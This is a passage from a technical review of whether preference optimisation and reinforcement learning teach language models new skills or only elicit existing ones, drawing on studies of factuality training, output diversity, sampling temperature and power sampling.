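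The other explanation is that the contrast gives the model information it lacked. Even if two weak models both make many mistakes, the differences between their answers favour correct answers on average if one model is right more often. Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, where a classifier adds up weighted inputs to give a yes-or-no answer. A student classifier is trained to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. On average, each update moves the student's weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to the same length.

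This direction always points partly towards the correct weights, because the better teacher is closer to them. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with many inputs these rarely align with the student's errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 inputs. Too much training can still undo the gain, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors.

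This looks more like teaching than elicitation, because the student has no better set of weights hidden inside it and the correction comes entirely from the teachers' labels. The proof shows that weak pairs can carry useful new information. But a language model is far more complicated than this student, so the proof doesn't show that weak pairs helped Tülu for the same reason.

*Olmo 3* (2025) argues directly that preference optimisation can add new capabilities. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model to prefer a large Qwen model's reasoning to a very small one's. Further SFT on the chosen outputs lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. On AIME 2025, DPO raised accuracy from 58.8% to 66.3%. Pass@k on AIME also rose, and the paper concludes that the gains are "not merely converting pass@k into pass@1".

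However, the Olmo evaluations normally draw only 32 answers per AIME problem. If the pass@k results use the same answers, the SFT model might still have solved the extra problems within a few hundred attempts. The chosen outputs also came from a model that scored 83.2 on average, well above the starting model, so any new capability could have come from their content as well as from the contrast with the rejected outputs.

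Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that chosen outputs from stronger models help more. They kept the rejected outputs the same and took the chosen ones from models of 4 to 49 billion parameters. As the model writing the chosen outputs got stronger, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and code scores rose steadily, even though all the pairs were about mathematics. The better solutions may have taught the starting model general reasoning habits, or made it use habits it already had more consistently.

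### Preferring truthful answers

Preference data seem to affect factual knowledge less than skills such as programming. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five public preference datasets. The code dataset raised their HumanEval scores by about 12 or 13 points, and the Tülu data raised their MATH scores by 11 and 7 points. But on MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice exam questions, no dataset raised either model's score by more than 1.2 points. The pairs probably contained few of the facts in the test, so these results are weak evidence about whether DPO can teach a fact that the pairs do contain.

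Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make models more accurate. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the chosen output.

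A second version used Llama 1's confidence instead of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one was the measure of confidence, and biographies with higher average confidence became the chosen outputs.

The researchers tested the models on 59 other people. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per biography.

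| Model | Training | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Llama 1 7B | DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 1 7B | DPO, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 |

Errors fell sharply in every case, and human checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama 1. Most of the change seems to come from the models leaving out doubtful claims. This is especially clear in the confidence version, which used no outside source of facts and reduced the number of correct claims as well as incorrect ones.

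Llama 2 also made about five more correct claims per biography after training with the Wikipedia rankings. The training pairs were about other people, so they are very unlikely to have supplied these facts. The model must have learned nearly all of them in pretraining, and DPO made it more likely to state them. This is good evidence of elicitation, although the test doesn't show whether the model learned anything new about the 296 people in the training data.

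### Training on facts the model lacks

SFT can add facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recall the identifiers of 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of the signs of disease. For example, ataxia (poor coordination) has the identifier HP:0001251. As *From memorization to generalization* notes, the identifiers are arbitrary, so a model cannot work them out from a term's meaning.

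Before training, the model recalled 2.8% of the identifiers. After 20 passes through the data, with five phrasings of each question, it had learned 71.9%. This figure counts a term as learned once the model has given the right identifier, so final accuracy may have been somewhat lower.

The researchers had also sampled the untrained model 50 times on each term, and they counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. The model learned 98.4% of these terms, in an average of 2.9 passes. It also learned 69.7% of the terms it had never got right, but these took 11.4 passes on average. Fifty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, so the model may have weakly known some terms in the second group. But it is implausible that it already knew hundreds of arbitrary seven-digit numbers even weakly, so most of the gains in that group count as teaching.

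The new knowledge hardly spread to other terms. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for genes and proteins, and withheld another 400. The model later gave the right identifier for 22 (5.8%) of the 379 withheld terms it had got wrong at the start. Nearly all the gains were among the roughly 40 terms of which it had latent knowledge. Training on some facts therefore elicited a few others, but taught almost none that were missing from the data. Training also caused the model to make mistakes at some point on 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology identifiers it had known at the start, mostly ones outside the training set.

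Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had already found a similar drawback in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, questions about people, places and works, and classed a fact as unknown if all 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers were wrong. During SFT, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With enough training it learned them all, but it then made more mistakes about facts it had known before.

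In the most extreme case, the model was trained only on facts it did not know. When training stopped at the best point, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions whose answers it had reliably known at the start. After 50 passes through the training data, this fell to 55.8%. Training equally long on facts the model sometimes got right caused almost no such loss. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly helps models use knowledge from pretraining. They tested only SFT and left open whether the same happens with DPO.

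Later work has looked for the cause. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged knowledge of people from pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. It also found that newly learned answers become more likely in unrelated contexts, so the model may give them in response to the wrong questions.

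DPO seems less suited than SFT to teaching facts like these. Suppose a pair prefers HP:0001251 to HP:0001252. The two outputs are the same up to the last digit, so the probabilities of the earlier digits cancel in the DPO loss, and the model is trained only on the choice between 1 and 2. SFT would train it on every digit. If the two identifiers differ from the first digit, DPO does cover all the digits, but the loss can also fall just because the rejected identifier becomes less likely. Preference runs are also often short. The Olmo developers pass through their preference data once, while the unknown identifiers took more than 11 passes to learn. However, the two training set-ups differ in many other ways.

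### How much one comparison can carry

The label on a preference pair records which of two outputs was preferred, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable or unreliable. If we can already predict the preferred output 90% of the time, the label adds 0.47 bits on average. If either output is equally likely to be better and the label is wrong 20% of the time, it carries only 0.28 bits. Unreliable labels may be common. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues studied, a separate reward model's preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels.

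More pairs do not always provide proportionally more information. Tian and colleagues' ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, but all 45 labels follow from a single ranking of the ten. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings, so the labels carry at most 21.8 bits per person, or about 6,450 bits for all 296 people. Choosing one identifier from the roughly 19,000 concepts in the Human Phenotype Ontology takes 14.2 bits, so specifying 800 of them takes about 11,400 bits, more than the biography labels could convey even if they were perfectly efficient. Real labels are far less efficient, since a biography by the SFT version of Llama 1 contains about 26 claims and the label does not show which ones are false.

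The text of an off-policy pair can carry much more information. An output that the starting model gives a one-in-a-billion probability carries about 30 bits, and a long solution by another model can carry hundreds. Much of this is wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, but it can also include a complete fact or an unfamiliar method. Distillation has the same advantage over RLVR, which rewards only answers the model sampled itself.

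A small amount of information can still have a large effect on skills. One bit is enough to tell a model which of two familiar methods works better, and the answer may apply to thousands of problems. The labels on Miao and colleagues' roughly 3,000 on-policy pairs carry at most about 3,000 bits. Counting the pass or fail result for all eight programs per problem raises this limit to about 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. That is too little to convey many new programs, but it could easily shift a model's habits, and it could specify a short general rule that the model had never followed. On-policy pairs are therefore unlikely to teach large numbers of separate facts, but the limit does not rule out their teaching a new skill.

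## What tuning does to the variety of outputs, and the role of temperature

If preference optimisation only makes a model's likely outputs more likely, repeated sampling from the tuned model should produce fewer different solutions. Tuned models do usually give less varied outputs. But this is weaker evidence of elicitation than it seems, because variety also falls when a model stops making mistakes or learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Comparisons of variety also depend on temperature, since a setting that suits one model can make another's outputs look repetitive or incoherent.

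The mathematics problem used earlier to illustrate the training objective shows how making mistakes rarer reduces variety. The starting model gave a short correct solution 2% of the time, a long correct one 18% of the time and a wrong answer 80% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, two outputs from this model differ 97% of the time. After ideal tuning with β = 0.25, they differ only 29% of the time. This drop comes entirely from wrong answers becoming rarer. Two correct solutions are as likely to differ as before (18%), because the short and long solutions keep their ratio of 1 to 9. If variety also falls among the correct outputs, training has departed from the ideal and may have made some correct solutions too rare to find.

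### Less varied summaries and solutions

Much of the early evidence came from summarisation. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and with PPO. The PPO models' summaries varied less in both wording and meaning than the SFT models' summaries.

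Wu, Li and Liu measured the variety of correct and incorrect answers separately in their loop of sampling and training. After each round, they drew 50 answers per problem from Mistral 7B at a temperature of 0.75. They counted distinct sequences of words, compared meanings with Sentence-BERT (a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning), and, for mathematics, counted distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect answers, so training did more than remove mistakes. Variety also fell with repeated SFT, which uses no rejected outputs, though repeated DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than repeated SFT did. But less variety need not mean fewer solved problems. In the similar loop that Qin and colleagues ran, the share of problems solved within 50 samples stayed about the same.

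Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured how each stage of training affects the variety of outputs. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with preference optimisation. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 texts at a temperature of 1.0. The Sentence-BERT diversity score, which is 0 when all the summaries mean the same, was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO. ORPO, which combines SFT and a preference term in a single loss, scored 0.32.

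The SFT data mattered too. With news summaries added to the SFT examples, the SFT model scored only 0.31 without any preference training. It also wrote better news summaries, which a judge model preferred to human-written ones 57% of the time, compared with 36% for the model fine-tuned only on Reddit posts. Some of the variety behind the 0.46 may therefore have come from poor summarising.

The lowest scores, 0.07 to 0.08, came from DPO and similar methods trained on off-policy pairs. For these pairs, Karouzos and colleagues used summaries written by a larger "teacher" model as the chosen responses and the dataset's original summaries as the rejected ones. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses" and goes on to report what the author argues or advises. The teacher used this template at almost the same rate (10.5%), while human writers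 and models trained without the teacher used it about 0.2% of the time. Variety collapsed here because the model had learned to copy the teacher's template. Since a fall in variety can accompany distillation as easily as elicitation, we can't use it to determine which has happened.

With the same teacher's data, PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO scored 0.25. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards each output relative to others for the same prompt. Both methods train on the model's own samples rather than directly on the teacher's text, which probably explains the difference.

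### Counting only programs that work

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety is of little use unless the outputs are also good, since random tokens would be the most varied outputs. They adapted 108 open-ended programming tasks from competition problems. Each task describes the input, such as a list of four-number tuples, and asks for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task, and the researchers ran every program on a fixed set of at least ten test inputs.

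A program is valid if it runs on all the inputs without an error and always returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every input. The main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs divided by 32. The score does not depend on how a program works, so two programs that check a list for duplicates, one with nested loops and one with a set, would count as one behaviour.

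The researchers compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using three styles of prompt. All the tuned versions produced more distinct valid programs than the base models. The reinforcement learning models beat the SFT models by 2.49 standard deviations (p = 0.004), but the DPO models beat them by only 0.39, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

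Shypula and colleagues found no significant difference in variety when they compared DPO and reinforcement learning models directly. In a variant where the programs had to return short lists of whole numbers, the DPO models were slightly ahead. So the comparison with SFT does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety better than DPO. It rests on nine pairs, from three Tülu models and three prompts, and the p value of 0.004 means that the reinforcement learning model came out ahead in all nine. Those reinforcement learning models had also been through DPO first.

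Among valid programs alone, models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning repeated the same behaviours more often than SFT models did. They still produced more variety overall because many more of their programs ran.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a quarter of an SFT model's programs are valid, and these are spread evenly over 100 behaviours. After tuning, three quarters are valid, but they cover only 20 behaviours.

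| | SFT model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs in 32 samples | 8 | 24 |
| Chance that two valid programs differ | 99% | 95% |
| Distinct behaviours in 32 samples | 8 | 14 |
| Distinct behaviours in 320 samples | 55 | 20 |

The tuned model produces more behaviours in 32 samples, although its valid programs are less varied. By 320 samples it has stopped producing new behaviours, while the SFT model has not. Real models won't divide their probability so evenly, but the example shows why a result at 32 samples may not hold at 320. Shypula and colleagues also call for tests with larger samples, to see whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner.

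Neither result shows whether tuning taught the models anything. An SFT model whose programs often crash may have generated the same ideas as the tuned model but failed to turn them into working code. Since the tasks have no right answer, they also can't show whether a tuned model solves problems that the SFT model could not.

The results for creative writing were less clear. Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini judge both the quality of the stories and how much they differed. Their statistical tests show that DPO increased variety adjusted for quality, but in the scores printed in their appendix, the SFT and DPO models both average 16.9 out of 100 over the 12 comparisons. This may be because DPO improved the stories but made them more alike. With the simplest prompt, for example, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's quality score from 59 to 89 but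 cut the difference between its stories from 60 to 31, so the combined score barely moved, from 19.8 to 18.1.

### One temperature for two models

All these comparisons depend on the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as multiplying every token's score by a constant greater than 1. If tuning only doubled all of a model's token scores, the tuned model at a temperature of 1 would be identical to the original at 0.5. Comparing the two models at the same temperature would then be the same as comparing the original with itself at two temperatures.

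Suppose such a model faces a set of problems that each depend on a choice between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The favoured token is right on 60% of the problems, and the other token is right on the rest. At a temperature of 1, the original model picks the favoured token 88% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 58% and a pass@10 of 89%. After tuning doubles the scores, the model picks the favoured token 98% of the time at the same temperature. Pass@1 rises slightly to 60%, and pass@10 falls to 67%. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2 would restore the original results exactly, even though at a temperature of 1 it looks more accurate but able to solve fewer problems.

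Real tuning changes which tokens are most probable as well as how concentrated the probabilities are, so a higher temperature cannot undo all of it. But if tuning makes the probabilities more concentrated, sampling both models at the same low temperature puts the tuned model at a disadvantage when many samples are drawn. A high temperature can harm the untuned model, which gives more probability to unsuitable tokens. The single setting of 0.6 in Gee and colleagues' code experiment could therefore have biased the results in either direction. Karouzos and colleagues, like Wu, Li and Liu, also measured variety at only one temperature, so part of the decline they found might disappear at a higher setting.

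*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied the temperature and the wording of the prompt for a later version of Codex and found, like Chen and colleagues, that the best temperature rises with the number of samples. The best settings for pass@1 used temperatures of 0 or 0.2, and the best for pass@10 and pass@100 used 0.6 or 0.8. The combination that was best for pass@1 scored 16.1 points below the best at pass@10 and 42.7 points below the best at pass@100. A gap is expected at a temperature of zero, because the extra samples are all copies of the first.

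The temperature can also change within an output. *Hot or Cold?* (2023) tested a method that adjusts it while the model writes. With 15 samples per problem, the code model CodeGeeX solved 40.9% of HumanEval, up from 36.0%, or about eight more problems. This gain came without any change to the model, but if it had followed tuning, the model might have seemed to have learned something.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) suggests that tuned models can reach their best pass@100 at far higher temperatures than those usually tested. The researchers sampled Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on HumanEval+ at 12 temperatures between 0.6 and 3.0. Pass@100 was 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 and peaked at 91.0% at 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3.0.

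A temperature of 2.6 would ruin the output of many base models, but it can suit a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1% at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, the second token's probability falls to about 0.02%, and a hundred samples will almost never include it. At 2.6, it rises to about 7%, so if that token begins a different and correct solution, the solution becomes easy to find by sampling.

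Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. *Don't Repeat Yourself* cites an analysis by Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), who found that a few suitable tokens usually hold most of the probability at each step, and that the many unlikely tokens include both suitable and unsuitable ones. A temperature high enough to reach the remaining suitable tokens therefore makes the unsuitable ones more likely too. In Shypula and colleagues' temperature sweep, a measure that ignored quality ranked the base version of Llama 3.1 as the most varied, although very few of its programs ran. Effective semantic diversity was low at both very low and very high temperatures.

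A fair comparison would therefore tune the temperature separately for each model and each number of samples. If a tuned model still solved fewer problems than its base model when both were given many samples, we could be more confident that training had made some solutions harder to sample.

### Keeping variety during training

The ideal solution preserves the relative probabilities of equally good outputs, so something else must reduce the variety of correct ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame how reinforcement learning measures the distance between the trained model and its target.

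Their target removes the starting model's incorrect outputs and keeps the correct ones in the same relative proportions. The exponential formula gives this target for rewards of 0 and 1 as β approaches zero. A model with limited capacity or training will not match the target exactly, so the result depends on which errors training penalises most.

The KL divergence between a model and a target distribution depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs and the target gives each a probability of 50%. One model always writes the first proof. Another writes each proof 45% of the time and something wrong the remaining 10%. Reinforcement learning uses KL(model ‖ target), known as the reverse KL. It gives a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, to the first model and an infinite penalty to the second, which sometimes writes things the target gives zero probability.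 The forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), gives the first model an infinite penalty for missing a proof and the second a penalty of only 0.11. The reverse KL therefore favours a model that is always right in one way over one that covers every correct proof but makes some mistakes, and the forward KL does the opposite.

Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, uses a number α to move between these two extremes. During training, the model writes proofs and a checker marks them. Apart from an upper limit, the reward for each output is

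(p / π)^(1−α) − 1

where p is the output's probability under the target and π is its probability under the model in training. A wrong proof has p = 0, so its reward is −1. A correct proof that already has the right probability gets 0. Now take a correct proof that should have a probability of 4% but has only 1%. At α = 0.25, its reward is 1.83, so training strongly favours the neglected proof. At α = 0.999, its reward is only 0.001, almost the same as for any other correct proof. The reward then depends only on whether a proof is correct, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

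The researchers tested the method on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checkable proofs in Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and drew 256 samples for each of 200 other problems at a temperature of 1. A model trained with GRPO had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it by pass@16. With α close to 1, α-DPG matched the reinforcement learning methods at pass@1 and usually had a higher pass@256. With α = 0.25, its pass@1 was lower but still well above the starting model's, and its pass@256 was the highest of the methods tested.

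They also sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many problems of medium or high difficulty easy, meaning the model solved them at least 80% of the time. But other problems that the starting model could solve went unsolved in all 256 attempts. At α = 0.25, fewer problems became easy, but only three that the starting model could solve went unsolved. More varied models, which used a wider range of lemmas in their proofs, tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

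For this model at least, raising pass@1 does not have to reduce coverage. A training method that deliberately protects rare correct proofs can improve both, although it gives up some of the gain at pass@1. The improvement at pass@256 is also consistent with elicitation. The target contains only proofs the starting model can write, and making a very rare one a few times more likely is enough for it to appear within 256 samples.

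Kruszewski and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning on checked answers does not create fundamentally new capabilities. Their direct evidence for this is thin. They sampled 16 proofs of one problem from each trained model and found that the starting model already gave all of them a high probability. On this problem, GRPO had collapsed so far that its 16 proofs were identical. The study also did not test DPO. DPO's loss comes from the same reverse KL objective, but it trains on fixed pairs, so its errors may differ.

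### Recovering lost solutions

*Don't Repeat Yourself* tests whether a model that has already lost variety can get it back. Qwen3-4B-Instruct first writes five solutions to each programming problem. Each time, the prompt includes its earlier solutions and asks for a different one. The researchers then fine-tune the model to produce each of the five from the problem alone, a method they call DRY-SFT. They don't remove incorrect solutions or give any reward, so the training contains no information about which solutions work.

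The table shows results in per cent on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and DS-1000, a set of data science problems. In the control, the prompt also asked for varied solutions, but the model wrote each of its five training solutions without seeing the others. All the models used a temperature of 0.8.

| Test | Start, pass@1 | DRY-SFT, pass@1 | Start, pass@100 | Control, pass@100 | DRY-SFT, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
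| HumanEval+ | 75.7 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 |

DRY-SFT did slightly worse with one sample and much better with a hundred. The control hardly improved, so the gain came from showing the model its earlier solutions as it wrote new ones. Asking for variety and training on the model's own code were not enough alone. The working solutions also became more varied in structure. On HumanEval+, the average difference between their syntax trees rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

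These experiments used the same problems for training and testing, but memorising answers doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose on all three benchmarks, by 17 points on DS-1000. Training on HumanEval+ improved results on MBPP+ almost as much as training on MBPP+ itself. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to try different approaches.

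The starting model failed all 200 attempts on 600 problems across the three benchmarks. DRY-SFT solved 244 of these at least once, but failed on 37 others that the starting model had solved. Under a definition that allows 200 samples at this temperature, the 244 successes would count as teaching. Yet the model wrote all its own training data, and nobody told it which solutions were correct. The starting model may have been able to solve many of these problems when it could see its earlier attempts, but not with the plain prompt. A definition based on a sampling budget therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the number of samples and the temperature.

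The starting model could probably have solved some of these problems with the plain prompt too, since 200 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. On HumanEval+, raising its temperature to 2.6 closed about half of the gap in pass@100, and the remaining five points could be chance. But even at that temperature, its working programs were less varied in structure than DRY-SFT's (0.18 compared with 0.26).

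The researchers also applied DRY-SFT to nine open models and compared the gain in pass@100 with how varied each model's working programs were beforehand. Initial variety explained 65% of the differences in the gain (R² = 0.65). The six least varied models gained between 2.8 and 21.5 points, while some of the more varied ones lost coverage. We would expect this pattern if earlier post-training had hidden some of the models' solutions, since the models with the most hidden would have the most to recover. But the sample is only nine models, and they differ in much more than variety.

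The experiment did not sample the base version of Qwen3-4B, so it cannot show that post-training hid these solutions. If the base model had found them and the instruction-tuned model had not, that would show that tuning made them harder to reach. The researchers also leave open whether the different solutions were already in the model's weights or whether the model worked them out by reading its earlier attempts. In the second case, DRY-SFT would have trained the model to do by default what it could already do with help from the prompt, which is closer to teaching than to making a rare output common again.

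Either way, the result weakens comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model, because such a model can fail hundreds of times on a problem it could solve with another prompt or temperature. If preference optimisation then raises its pass@100, the new successes may be solutions that an earlier stage of tuning had made rare.

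## Matching tuned models by sampling the untuned model differently

If tuning only makes good outputs more frequent, sampling the untuned model better should produce a similar gain without changing its weights. Researchers have tried this with new sampling methods, with fixed prompts, and by supplying the first word or two of the answer. With these methods, some untuned models perform almost as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning. However, much of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature, and on hard problems the best-known sampler recovers little of the gain from training. Most of these experiments compare against RLVR rather than DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about preference optimisation.

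### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole outputs

Temperature acts on one token at a time, and the most probable next token doesn't always begin the most probable output. Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same completion. Opening B has probability 0.6 but leads to ten equally likely completions, so each output that starts with B has probability 0.06. The most probable output is therefore the one that starts with A.

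A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token and rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance of choosing A falls from 40% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. If we square the probabilities of whole outputs instead, A gets 0.16 and the ten B outputs get 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, so A's chance rises to 82%.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ by a look-ahead factor for each token. This factor is the sum of the probabilities of every possible continuation after that token, with each probability raised to the chosen power before adding. In the example, the factor is 1 for A and 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, for B. Multiplying the token-level weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives 0.16 and 0.036 again.

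Sharpening the distribution over whole outputs gives the same distribution that Huang and colleagues derived for a model trained to favour outputs to which it already assigns high probability. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model in this way, sampling directly from the untuned model's sharpened distribution should give scores similar to the tuned model's.

### Karan and Du's sampler

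Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole output to the power α = 4. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because its rescaling constant, like Z in the derivation of DPO, is impossible to compute. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. It builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

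1. The model extends the text by one block at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler either keeps the new version or goes back to the old one.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

In the third step, the sampler keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new))

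where p is an output's probability under the model and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce it. The second ratio corrects for the fact that some versions come up more often as proposals. In the example with two openings, take α = 2 and let the model rewrite from the start at a temperature of 0.5. It proposes the A output 31% of the time and each B output 7% of the time. The formula gives 10 for a move from a B output to A, so the sampler always accepts it. For the reverse move it gives 0.1, so the sampler accepts one time in ten. After enough steps, the sampler would spend 82% of its time on A, as intended.

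The sampler never uses a known answer or a test. Karan and Du compared it with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. They tested mathematics on MATH500 (500 of the MATH test problems), code on HumanEval, and science on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions). The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
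|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Untuned | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untuned | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Starting model | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
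| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. On HumanEval, it solved about six more problems than GRPO with one model and ten more with the other. But the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so the HumanEval result doesn't show that sampling can replace training on code. With Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat GRPO by 60 points on code, but this shows even less about what successful training adds, because GRPO had made the model worse at code. Phi-3.5-mini was also already instruction-tuned, although Karan and Du call it a base model.

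The sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Its final answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens, close to GRPO's 671 and longer than the untuned model's 600 under ordinary sampling, although the method does not explicitly reward length.

Power sampling also seemed to preserve variety. With several samples per problem, the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more MATH500 problems using power sampling than the GRPO-tuned version did. Ordinary sampling from the untuned model caught up when given more samples, as we would expect if power sampling only finds existing solutions sooner.

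But a high pass@k doesn't prove that a method preserves variety, as Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) point out in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Suppose a model gives each of three correct solutions a probability of 10% and one wrong solution 15%, and spreads the other 55% thinly over hundreds of other wrong answers. In a majority vote over many samples, the correct answer beats the most common wrong one by 30% to 15%. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases the correct share to 37%, so pass@k rises. But the wrong solution that had 15% now has nearly all of the remaining 63%, so it wins the vote. In their experiments, replacing ordinary samples with power samples lowered majority-vote accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

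### Faster samplers and the share due to low temperature

Later methods need less computation. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor by sampling possible continuations, which makes their method more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the more promising ones. It runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites answers mainly from positions where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

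Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) use a similar idea in their own *Reasoning with Sampling*. The choice between two proof strategies often comes near the start of an answer, so a rewrite from a random position will usually change only details. Their sampler instead favours positions where the model's uncertainty has just jumped. They also reran Karan and Du's method on five models. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the three base models on HumanEval and AIME 2026.

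| Model | Test | Untuned | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampler | Zhou and colleagues' sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 33.0 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 31.0 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | HumanEval | 47.6 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2026 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2026 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 13.1 |
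| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2026 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

On HumanEval, low temperature alone produced 86% to 93% of the gain from Karan and Du's sampler across the five models. One unsuitable token can make a program fail its tests, so a tuned model with more concentrated probabilities could score much higher without learning anything new about programming. Looking ahead mattered more on AIME, although scores there remained low.

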